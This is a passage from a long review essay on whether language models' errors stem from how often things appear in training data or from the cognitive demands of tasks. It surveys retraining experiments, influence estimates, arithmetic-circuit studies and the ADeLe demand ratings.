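| 10 steps | 90% | 32% |
| 20 steps | 82% | 29% |

In this case, three rare steps would matter much more than ten additional common ones. If only the number of steps mattered, the two columns would be the same. For chains of any length,

log P(success) = (common steps × log p_common) + (rare steps × log p_rare)

Researchers can estimate the two probabilities separately as long as the numbers of common and rare steps don't rise together. They should also check each step, because the equation assumes that an error on a rare step doesn't make later common steps less accurate. The training data would need to include chains of every length, or long chains would be unfamiliar too. The common and rare operations should use the same tokens.

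Steps are hard to count because their number depends on the method a model uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how many times models could add the same number before they failed. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 additions onward. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right at every length up to 300 because it multiplied instead, so it would be wrong to count 300 additions as 300 steps for Haiku.

Several studies come close to this design. The cipher regression by Prabhakar and colleagues included both step count and task frequency, but for only one procedure. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lengthened logic problems and renamed their variables. Models did best with single letters, which are probably the usual format in training text, and worst with random 20-character strings. Long strings also take more tokens and are harder to copy, so the result may not be due to familiarity.

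*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) has the most control over training. It used artificial problems built from known basic operations and varied how often the model saw particular contexts during pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed on contexts the model had almost never seen. Once those contexts made up more than about 1% of the pretraining data, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 60 percentage points. Frequency seems to have mattered only up to a low threshold. But the study varied the frequency of contexts, not of the individual operations in a chain.

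*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) offers a way to measure how familiar each step is to an existing model. For every token in a chain of thought, the method finds the longest run of preceding text that also occurs before that token in the pretraining corpus. It then compares the model's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens with how often each one follows that text in the corpus. Researchers could combine the resulting scores with step counts for a model whose training text is public, such as Olmo 3. They would still have to match common and rare steps for difficulty, because the scores measure only how familiar the wording is.

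## Experiments that change the training data

GPT-J multiplied better by 24 than by 23. A training experiment can show whether this is because 24 is more common or because it is easier to multiply by, which can't be determined by counting how often each number appears in the training data. Researchers train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy gets many more examples with 23. The arithmetic is the same for both, so if the copy with more examples is better at multiplying by 23, by more than training runs normally vary, the extra examples are the cause.

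Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on facts, but they deleted all of a fact's documents at once. Setting the number of examples to 1, 10, 100 and so on also shows how many are enough.

Each version of the training data requires training another model, so researchers use small models, which may fail for reasons that don't apply to large ones. They also tend to use made-up tasks, because nobody can find every example of addition in a web corpus. Text about prices, dates and football scores can help a model learn addition, but the rest of the corpus gives little help with a made-up task. A made-up task may therefore need more direct examples than a real one.

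### Sixty verbs

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind on BERT. English verbs agree with their subjects, so "the section adds nothing" is correct and "the section add nothing" is not. The rule is the same for every verb, so the strongest form of the demand account predicts equal accuracy on all of them.

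They first trained BERT on Wikipedia and tested it on grammatical nonsense sentences, in which only the subject shows which verb form is right. BERT chose the wrong form 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence, and 17.6% when they never had. A model that had only memorized subject-verb pairs would have been wrong on half of the unseen pairs, so BERT had learned something like a general rule.

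The model's errors still depended heavily on frequency. The error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as "combats". But a form that is more common than the other is usually common in absolute terms too, so these figures don't show whether relative or absolute frequency matters.

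Wei and colleagues removed every sentence that contained any of 60 verbs from BERT's training data, then put back a chosen number of those sentences and retrained the model. In one set of nine models, the singular and plural forms of each verb were equally common, and each form appeared between 1 and 10,000 times. Errors in choosing between the forms fell steadily as that number rose. In another set, they kept one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other. Making the wrong form more common raised the error rate, even though the right form appeared as often as before.

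They then trained small classifiers to detect, from BERT's internal representations, whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the classifiers made about as many errors as BERT did. BERT had apparently not learned which form of these verbs was singular and which was plural, and it needed between 10 and 100 examples to learn this.

When the right form was merely outnumbered, the classifiers did as well as before, but BERT still tended to pick the common form. The argument from Bayes' rule explains this better than missing knowledge does. However, a classifier can detect information that a model doesn't use, so BERT may not have been applying the grammatical rule to these verbs.

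### Which country is larger?

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in OLMo 2's training text, but Brazil is much larger. A model could pick the country that appeared more often in training, pick whichever comes first or last in the question, or compare the areas.

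To tell which of these a model was doing, they fitted a regression to its choices at regular points in training. The predictors were how often each country had appeared so far, the order of the two names, and the true areas. They measured each predictor's importance by how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices without it. This probably understates the importance of both frequency and area, because larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so the regression can partly make up for the loss of one by using the other.

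The models had 163 million parameters, though the study's ICML 2026 abstract describes an earlier version with 124 million. Each model was trained on two passes through about a billion tokens. Most of the tokens were ordinary text, but some were from sentences that gave the right answer to a comparison.

| Share of comparison sentences | Chooses the more frequent country | Chooses by position | Compares areas |
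|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Same | Until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Same | Briefly | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The full training run had 7,560 steps. Chan and colleagues evaluated the models every 200 steps, so the preference for frequent countries may have peaked earlier than the table shows.

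Memorized answers don't explain the last phase. When the comparison sentences omitted a fifth of the country pairs, a model trained with 1% of such sentences still came to rely on area for those pairs, about as much as for the others.

They then changed how often each country appeared. With ordinary text, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least common. When they chose text and comparison sentences that mentioned countries about equally, the ratio fell to 11. The early preference for frequent countries almost vanished, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. The preference weakened less when they balanced only the ordinary text, so the ICML abstract overstates the result a little when it says the phase disappears.

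This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early preference. But balancing the mentions changes the topics as well as the counts, because it means dropping some text about American politics and adding text about, say, Madagascar.

With ordinary frequencies, the preference never went away completely. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

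### The same phases in OLMo 2

Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in saved versions of OLMo 2, whose training text had no added comparison sentences. They tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, such as people's birth years and films' box-office earnings, asking each question in both directions. After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine that asked for the lesser item, such as the smaller or earlier one. The more common name is usually wrong in those cases, so the choices didn't just reflect early learning of the correct answers.

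On the question about countries' areas, the larger models eventually learned to compare and the smaller ones didn't:

| Parameters | Accuracy after 9 billion tokens | Accuracy at the end | When it began comparing areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62% | 61% | Never |
| 7 billion | 67% | 65% | Never |
| 13 billion | 67% | 74% | About 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 56% | 85% | About 400 billion tokens |

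The smallest model's accuracy fell from 67% after 5 billion tokens to 44% after 693 billion, presumably because choosing the more common country is right more often than choosing by position. A model can therefore get worse at a question during training if it replaces a frequency shortcut with a less useful one.

The phases also occur in these larger models, but nobody altered the models' training text, so this result does not show that frequency causes the phases there.

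### How common a task has to be

Huang and colleagues invented tasks and inserted examples of them into OLMo's training text. They gave 100 random words a hidden order. In the comparison task, "address analyze pony" means that "address" comes before "analyze", because "pony" stands for "true". The second task was to add the two words' hidden positions, with sums wrapping around to zero at 100. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and they kept half for testing so that a model couldn't do well by memorizing.

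A batch of training text for the comparison task had about 4 million tokens, and the longest runs had about 50,000 batches. These are the main results for that task:

| Examples per batch | Total in a full run | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 500,000 to 5 million | Models of every size followed about the same course, and larger ones learned faster |
| 1 | 50,000 | Smaller models stopped improving one after another, while larger ones went on |

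The effect of size therefore changed somewhere between ten examples per batch and one. Huang and colleagues mapped accuracy for each combination of size and frequency rather than giving a single cutoff for each size.

Addition was harder than comparison. Only the larger models learned to add pairs they had not seen, and only when the examples were frequent. To compare the models' internal representations of the two tasks, the researchers made addition over 3,000 times as common as comparison. This suggests that the number of examples a model needs depends a lot on the task, though the ratio doesn't measure how much harder addition is.

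The timing of the examples mattered too. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left the models worse at the task than inserting one in every batch, although the total was the same. Two facts that appear equally often in a corpus could therefore differ in difficulty because mentions of one are bunched together.

### When the training text contains wrong answers

A common wrong answer can make a question hard even if the question demands very little. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. In some corpora, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed a single false rule, while in others each contained a random error.

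When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the models preferred whichever answer was more common in the training data. They chose the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models showed no clear preference. The questions were the same in each case, so their cognitive demand can't explain the change.

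The results look much better when the errors are random. With right and wrong solutions equally common, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right one the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov warns that this figure can mislead. Suppose a problem has one right answer and 12 possible wrong ones, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the right answer wins every comparison with a single wrong answer even though the model has no bias toward the truth.

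A fairer measure compares the right answer with all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this, however many wrong answers there are. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59%, so it modestly favored the right answer. Three smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they spread probability over answers that never appeared in training.

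Even when wrong answers were more common in the training data, the model answered correctly more often than their frequencies would predict. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching those frequencies would give 20% accuracy, and the model reached 36%. That was still far below the 56% it reached with one error per correct solution.

Krestnikov originally suggested that models prefer whichever set of answers they can compress into the shortest description, but later withdrew the claim that the strength of the preference depends on the length of that description. Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the share fell to about 43% in a model with 474 million parameters, compared with 55% for random errors. However, the corpora contained different problems, and the lower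 share might mean that the model was less confident in the right answer, not that it had adopted the wrong ones.

### Varying frequency and complexity together

Most of these experiments hold complexity fixed, so they can show that frequency matters but not how much compared with demand. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* comes closer to a crossed design. Its models had 100 million parameters and solved arithmetic word problems set in different contexts, such as zoos and schools. In pretraining, one context was common and had problems of 2 to 20 operations, while the other was rare and had only two-operation problems.

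All the models were then trained with reinforcement learning on equal amounts of both contexts, at every problem length. They improved even on problems with 20 operations if the rare context had made up 1% of their pretraining data, the threshold mentioned earlier. The pretraining problems in that context could all be short.

A second experiment varied only the number of operations. Pretraining had included problems of up to 10 operations. Further training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, also helped them with problems of 15 to 20. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond what the models could already do. Longer problems remained harder, as the demand account predicts, but the training also helped with lengths it didn't include, which a simple count of similar examples wouldn't predict.

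Models that have the basic skills can't always combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if earlier training had included two-problem chains, even though the models could already solve the separate problems. Linking the problems seems to be a skill that needs its own examples. The researchers note that this conflicts with another study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

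Huang and colleagues also varied the frequency and complexity of the tasks they used to train their small artificial networks, making the common tasks simple and the rare ones complex. Frequency alone didn't predict the order in which the networks learned the tasks, but the utility formula described earlier predicted it well. This supports a mixed account, but the experiment included no common complex tasks or rare simple ones, so it doesn't measure the two effects separately.

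Complexity for a model may also differ from complexity for a person. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small models learning arithmetic often mastered the higher-place digits of an answer before the lower ones, whereas people work from right to left so they can carry. The study attributes this order to correlations in the training data. Someone rating the steps by how people do them would have misjudged which were hardest for these models.

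### Larger models and longer training

The experiments support two causal effects of frequency. A model doesn't learn a word or task if it has seen too few examples of it. When two answers compete, a model tends to choose the more common one, sometimes even when it seems to have learned enough to choose correctly.

A shortage of training examples matters less for larger models, at least up to the 4 billion parameters that Huang and colleagues tested. It is less clear that larger models stop favoring common answers. All four OLMo 2 models stopped relying mainly on how common a country was, but McCoy and colleagues found that o1, a far more capable model, still decoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones.

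Longer training helps only some models. In small models, the preference for frequent countries faded within the first 1,000 steps, but OLMo 2's two smallest models still couldn't compare countries properly after about 4 trillion tokens. Ten times more training didn't help the narrow networks described earlier either, so they weren't failing simply because they had seen too few examples in total.

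In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the benefit of training is so uneven. They trained more than 100 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, and tracked how well each one predicted individual tokens in fixed passages. A model typically predicted a token badly for a long time, improved quickly, and then leveled off. The improvement came at about the same point in separate training runs, and some tokens were still unlearned when training ended. More training therefore helps mainly with the tokens a model is about to learn.

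None of these experiments varied how often a single number appears and then tested multiplication. They show that frequency can cause failures on a verb, a comparison or a made-up task, but it is still unknown why GPT-J has trouble with 23.

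## Influential training documents and arithmetic circuits inside models

Researchers can study a model that is already trained instead of retraining one on altered text. Some estimate which training documents contributed to an answer, and others trace which parts of the model compute it. Either approach might show whether GPT-J relies on training text about the number 23 or on a general method when it multiplies by 23.

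### Estimating a document's influence

Measuring a document's influence exactly would mean removing it and retraining the model, which nobody could do for every document. Influence functions, a method from statistics, instead estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the document counted for slightly more in training. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the direction in which extra training on the document would push the model's parameters.
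2. Adjust for the rest of the training text, which resists some changes to the parameters more than others.
3. Check whether the adjusted change makes the answer more or less probable.

As a formula, this is

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the push from the document, g is the direction that would make the answer more probable, and H measures how sharply the model's overall training error rises when its parameters change. In a model with a single parameter, these would be ordinary numbers, and if d were 2, g were 3 and H were 10, the influence would be 0.6. If the rest of the training text hardly constrained the parameter and H were 1, the same document would have an influence of 6.

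For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. They typically treat the model's layers as independent and leave out its attention layers, which move information between words.

### Documents that show a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million training documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The models wrote out their steps for the reasoning questions, which involved finding the slope of a line, solving a linear equation or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

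A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem usually had a similar influence on other slope problems with different numbers. Different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. The slope problems have similar wording, but control questions that looked similar and required no reasoning mostly didn't show this correlation in document influence.

The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Many of the top documents for slope problems instead showed how to calculate a slope, in code or with the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). At least one such document was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20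 with the larger one.

The lack of answers among the highly ranked documents is better evidence for the two-step sums than for the other problems. The researchers searched part of the 5 million documents and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 sums, so those answers were available but didn't rank highly. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps, so most of the answers may not have been in the sample.

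These results suggest that the frequency account has often relied on the wrong count. For example, few documents contain both of the points (3, 10) and (5, 18), but many contain the formula for the slope of a line through two points. A model that learned from those documents could calculate that the slope here is 4. The relevant count would then be the number of documents that show the procedure.

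However, that count is the same for every slope problem, just as it is for all 25 shift ciphers, so it can't explain why a model solves one slope problem and fails another. The cause would have to be harder arithmetic or rarer numbers. The study can't show which, because Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of reasoning problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. They also did not count how often each procedure appears in the corpus and compare the counts with accuracy.

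The ranking covers only a sample of the training text, since ranking all of it would take about as much computation as training the model. Rare documents outside the sample could have had more influence on the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models would hardly need rare documents to learn subtraction and multiplication with small numbers. Their analysis also leaves out the fine-tuning text, which may have taught the models to write out their steps.

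Influence estimates can also be wrong. Ruis and colleagues tested theirs by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining the model. This lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual methods ignore random differences between training runs, so some of a document's apparent influence may be specific to one run.

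### Common facts have a simpler internal form

For facts, there is a clearer link between counts and what happens inside a model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. A model represents "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers, s. For some relations, a single formula,

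o ≈ Ws + b

turns the list for any musician into the list, o, from which the model produces the instrument. The same W and b give "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. This is called a linear representation of the relation.

They tested how well such formulas worked for about two dozen relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models. For example, they used a formula to edit the model's representation of Miles Davis and checked whether the model then answered "guitar". The success rate rose with the logarithm of how often the subject and answer appeared together in training, with a correlation of 0.82, and correlated less strongly with counts of the subject or the answer alone.

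Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's pairs had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

(The abstract swaps the first two figures.) In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had good linear representations even early in training, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the stage of training. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

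These thresholds are averages for whole relations, so they don't show how many documents a model needs to learn one fact. A linear representation isn't necessary for a correct answer. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, even though stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average and edits worked 44% of the time. The study didn't change the training text, so another difference between the relations could contribute to the correlation.

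Merullo and colleagues also used the link in reverse to estimate counts in a corpus they treated as unknown. They trained a statistical model on OLMo's linear representations, answer probabilities and known counts, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an answer such as "trumpet" occurs were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained on GPT-J and applied the model to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

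The method is worse at estimating how often the subject and answer appear together, which is the count that matters most for facts. Its estimates of OLMo's counts were within a factor of ten 68% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing the average. Individual estimates can also be far off. The method put Princess Diana's count at 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and at 131 when it was about Prince Harry's, but the true count was 27,094.

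### Three accounts of how models add

Researchers studying how language models do arithmetic have looked for circuits, sets of parts inside a model that together carry out a task. They run the model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replace the activity of one part with its activity on a different problem, and see how much the answer changes.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its correct answers for one operation. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more probable. Others responded to features such as an even first number. When the answer to a subtraction is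 158, each active rule also makes many wrong answers more probable, but their combined effect is largest for 158.

The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. They defined the types of rule themselves, so a different list might have described the neurons equally well.

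Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more systematic method when they studied how GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 add numbers below 100. The models represented each number by its position on a line and on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle with 10 steps, 36 and 46 are at the same point because they end in the same digit. Adding 9 moves nine steps around this circle, from 6 past 0 to 5.

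Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed that GPT-J used these positions by replacing its internal activity with values calculated from the positions. They could not identify how the model rotates the circles, and their evidence was weaker for Llama.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces parts of the model with more interpretable ones trained to imitate them, so the result only approximates the original model. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorized table of one-digit sums to get the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

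These findings are fairly compatible, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents algorithms and heuristics as opposing views. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with two steps, and Claude's two paths resemble the line and the circle with ten steps.

### Long numbers

All three mechanisms would probably make long numbers harder. If a model has computed the last digit of a sum, its estimate of the sum must be within 5 of the right answer to determine the other digits. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 100, but only 0.005% for a sum near 100,000. A model could use more circles or more rules for longer numbers, but it would also have to combine numbers split across several tokens. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark tested such numbers. A model could avoid the problem by using a chain of thought to handle a few digits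 at a time.

GPT-J's mistakes on two-digit sums fit this explanation. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high, so the last digit was usually right. Failing to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but answers that low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Someone who rated these sums by how much carrying they require would therefore have misjudged their difficulty for GPT-J.

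### Common numbers

It is less clear that the mechanisms would make common numbers easier. A rule that covered every even number would work equally well for common and rare ones, but the rules in Llama had gaps. A neuron that responds to most even numbers might miss a few. If training leaves more gaps for numbers it includes less often, rare numbers would be harder. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama got wrong had more applicable rules than those it got right, but that these rules favored the correct answer slightly less. They did not compare these results with how often the numbers occur.

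Claude's table for adding last digits should be less sensitive to a number's frequency. Claude uses the entry for 6 and 9 in 36 + 59, 76 + 19 and every other sum of two numbers ending in those digits. The entry was also active when Claude predicted a publication year from a journal's volume number, so text with no explicit sums may help train it. The relevant count would be how often a pair of last digits has to be added, in any context.

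The circles also depend on more than how often a number occurs. *Convergent Evolution* replaced every number in a corpus with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. A model trained on this text showed the usual periodic patterns, but the last digit of a number could no longer be recovered from the model's representation of it. In another version, each passage could contain only one number. Recovery of the last digit then scored 45, compared with 85 for the original text, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models evidently need training text in which numbers appear in meaningful contexts, including alongside other numbers.

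Frequency has a more direct effect when the model writes its answer. Small digits are more common than large ones in ordinary text, partly because of Benford's law, under which a number starts with the digit d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in OLMo 2's corpus. They then tested six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and the first wrong digit in an answer was especially likely to be small. The bias came mainly from certain neurons in the later layers, and removing some of them corrected some of the errors. This is good evidence that a preference for common digits causes mistakes, though the researchers counted digits in a different corpus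 from the ones these models were trained on.

Arithmetic may also have more in common with recalling facts than the influence study suggests. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of OLMo 2's weights that mattered least across its training text as a whole. The model relied on these parts more when reciting memorized passages. Without them, it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning in general or at finding facts in a supplied passage. A model might therefore learn the procedure for calculating a slope from many documents, but do the subtraction with narrow rules that work better for some numbers than others.

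Circuit studies could test this on GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues' method works for multiplication when each number is a single token, so researchers could compare 23 × 12 = 276 with 24 × 12 = 288 and see whether the neurons favor the first answer less strongly. They would need many such pairs, matched for size and arithmetic shortcuts. They would also need to include problems the model gets wrong, because both studies of GPT-J relied mainly on correct answers to find the parts of the model involved.

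## Predicting success from rated cognitive demands

Most of the experiments so far varied how common something is and tried to keep its cognitive demands the same. Zhou and colleagues instead rated the cognitive demands of 16,108 test items, gave the items to 15 language models, and checked how well the ratings predicted which items each model would get right. The strongest form of the frequency account implies that ratings of reasoning and knowledge should add little to what an item's familiarity already predicts.

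### Rating the items

The items in the ADeLe battery come from 20 existing benchmarks and include law-school admission questions, medical calculations and olympiad mathematics. GPT-4o rated each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. On the natural science scale, the water cycle is an example of level 2, Newton's laws of motion of level 3 and string theory of level 5.

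The remaining scales are atypicality and volume. Volume is the time a competent person would need to read and complete the item. Each level is about ten times as long as the one before, so level 2 is 1 to 10 minutes and level 3 is 10 to 100 minutes. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Five people also rated a sample of items and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings matched it well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Having models rate demand still calls for some caution. In *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (2026), AI tools sorted maths tasks by cognitive demand with an average accuracy of 62%. They chose the middle categories too often and particularly struggled to recognize memorization-only tasks, an important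 category here. That test used a different scheme, so GPT-4o may have done better with Zhou and colleagues' detailed rubrics.

### Reading an ability off a curve

A model's ability in natural science is the demand level at which its success rate falls to 50%. This measure excludes any item rated higher on another scale than on natural science, because the model might fail it for a different reason.

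Llama-3.1-405B's ability of 4.3 comes from 3,785 items, on which it averaged 62%. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower the average to below 40%, but accuracy at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability.

The rule for leaving out items makes these curves less useful for separating demand from familiarity. At a natural science level of 2, every remaining item has an atypicality of 2 or less, while at level 5 atypicality can be as high as 5. Items can therefore become more unusual as they require more science, which could account for some of the fall in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on the correlations between the scales.

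The rule also treats a 4 on one scale as higher than a 3 on any other. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which rates 18 capabilities in a similar way, doesn't assume that levels on different scales are equivalent. A 4 for working memory and a 4 for understanding other minds are both high, but one may be harder to meet than the other.

### Predicting individual answers

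For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. One tree might check whether an item's logical reasoning rating is above 3, then whether the item needs graduate-level science, and end with an estimate of the model's chance of success. The forests received only the 19 ratings as input, not the questions.

The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random item the model got right above a random item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The average across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 0.838. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o, which is not the share of predictions that were right.

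In a harder test, the forests predicted results on whole benchmarks left out of their training, and the average fell to 0.747. Zhou and colleagues compared this with two predictors that used the text of the question. One averaged numerical representations of the words, and scored 0.805 on familiar benchmarks but 0.480 on new ones, slightly worse than guessing. The other, a fine-tuned Llama model, scored 0.840 and 0.692. The demand ratings evidently predict results on new kinds of item better than vocabulary does. But neither text-based predictor used corpus counts, so the comparison didn't test word frequency.

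A single difficulty rating can provide much of the same predictive power. When GPT-4o rated how difficult each question seemed from 1 to 5, that rating scored 0.729 on familiar benchmarks and about 0.70 on new ones. A general impression of difficulty may combine rarity and demand, so the forests' success doesn't show that the 18 scales separate the two.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula much closer to the demand account, with no training on the models' successes and failures beyond the ability curves. For each of the 18 scales, they put ability minus demand into the standard logistic curve to get a chance of success. They added the chance of guessing correctly and combined the 19 values, x₁ to x₁₉, with

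S = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + x₁₉ʳ) / 19)^(1/r)

If r is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so a surplus in one ability can make up for a shortage in another. Lower values of r give more weight to the shortage, and at r = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. For example, if an item has only three demands, and the model exceeds two of them by 2 levels but falls 3 levels short of the third, the three chances are 88%, 88% and 5%. Their ordinary average is 60%, and their geometric mean is 33%.

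The formula scored 0.741 with r = 1, 0.738 with r = 0 and 0.757 with r = 0.25. These scores are well above guessing, which gives some support to the basic idea of comparing abilities with demands, but they are well below the random forest's 0.838. The forest can weight some ratings more than others, whereas the formula treats atypicality, logical reasoning and everyday knowledge alike.

### Leaving out atypicality, volume and unguessability

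To find out how much the predictions depend on familiarity, length and answer format, Zhou and colleagues trained forests without those three ratings, and others with nothing else. These are the average AUROCs:

| Ratings used | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
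| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

Leaving out the three ratings barely matters. If atypicality were a good measure of frequency, this would be strong evidence against the view that frequency explains most of an item's difficulty. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test items, leaves out atypicality and volume, and the table suggests that this loses little.

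The three ratings still predict a good deal by themselves. On familiar benchmarks, they alone achieve 72% of the full set's improvement over guessing, and the 16 other ratings alone achieve 97%. On new benchmarks, the figures are 58% and 94%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because the two groups overlap in what they predict, and the comparison doesn't show which group is responsible for the overlap.

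The three ratings predicted success less well for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, they scored 0.741 for GPT-4o and 0.598 for o1. The other 16 ratings also did worse for o1, but their score fell less, from 0.790 to 0.705. Perhaps o1 handles long or unusual items better or seldom has to guess.

Atypicality probably isn't the main reason why the three ratings work. Zhou and colleagues measured each rating's importance by shuffling its values among the items and checking how much the predictions got worse. These are the ranks among the 19 ratings:

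| Rating | OpenAI models | Llama models | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypicality | 8th | 8th | 10th |
| Volume | 10th | 7th | Below 10th |
| Unguessability | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |

Unguessability's high rank makes sense, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The number of options may also reveal which benchmark an item comes from. If most ten-option questions come from one benchmark, the forest can learn the model's average score there and predict fairly well without any information about familiarity. That wouldn't help on a new benchmark, which may partly explain the fall from 0.742 to 0.644. Predictions from the 16 demand ratings worsened by about the same amount, however, so those ratings may also reveal the benchmark.

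The ranks probably understate atypicality's role, because when atypicality is shuffled, the forest can still use other ratings that tend to rise with it. A forest with atypicality as its only rating would show how well atypicality predicts success without help from length and answer format, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### What the atypicality rating measures

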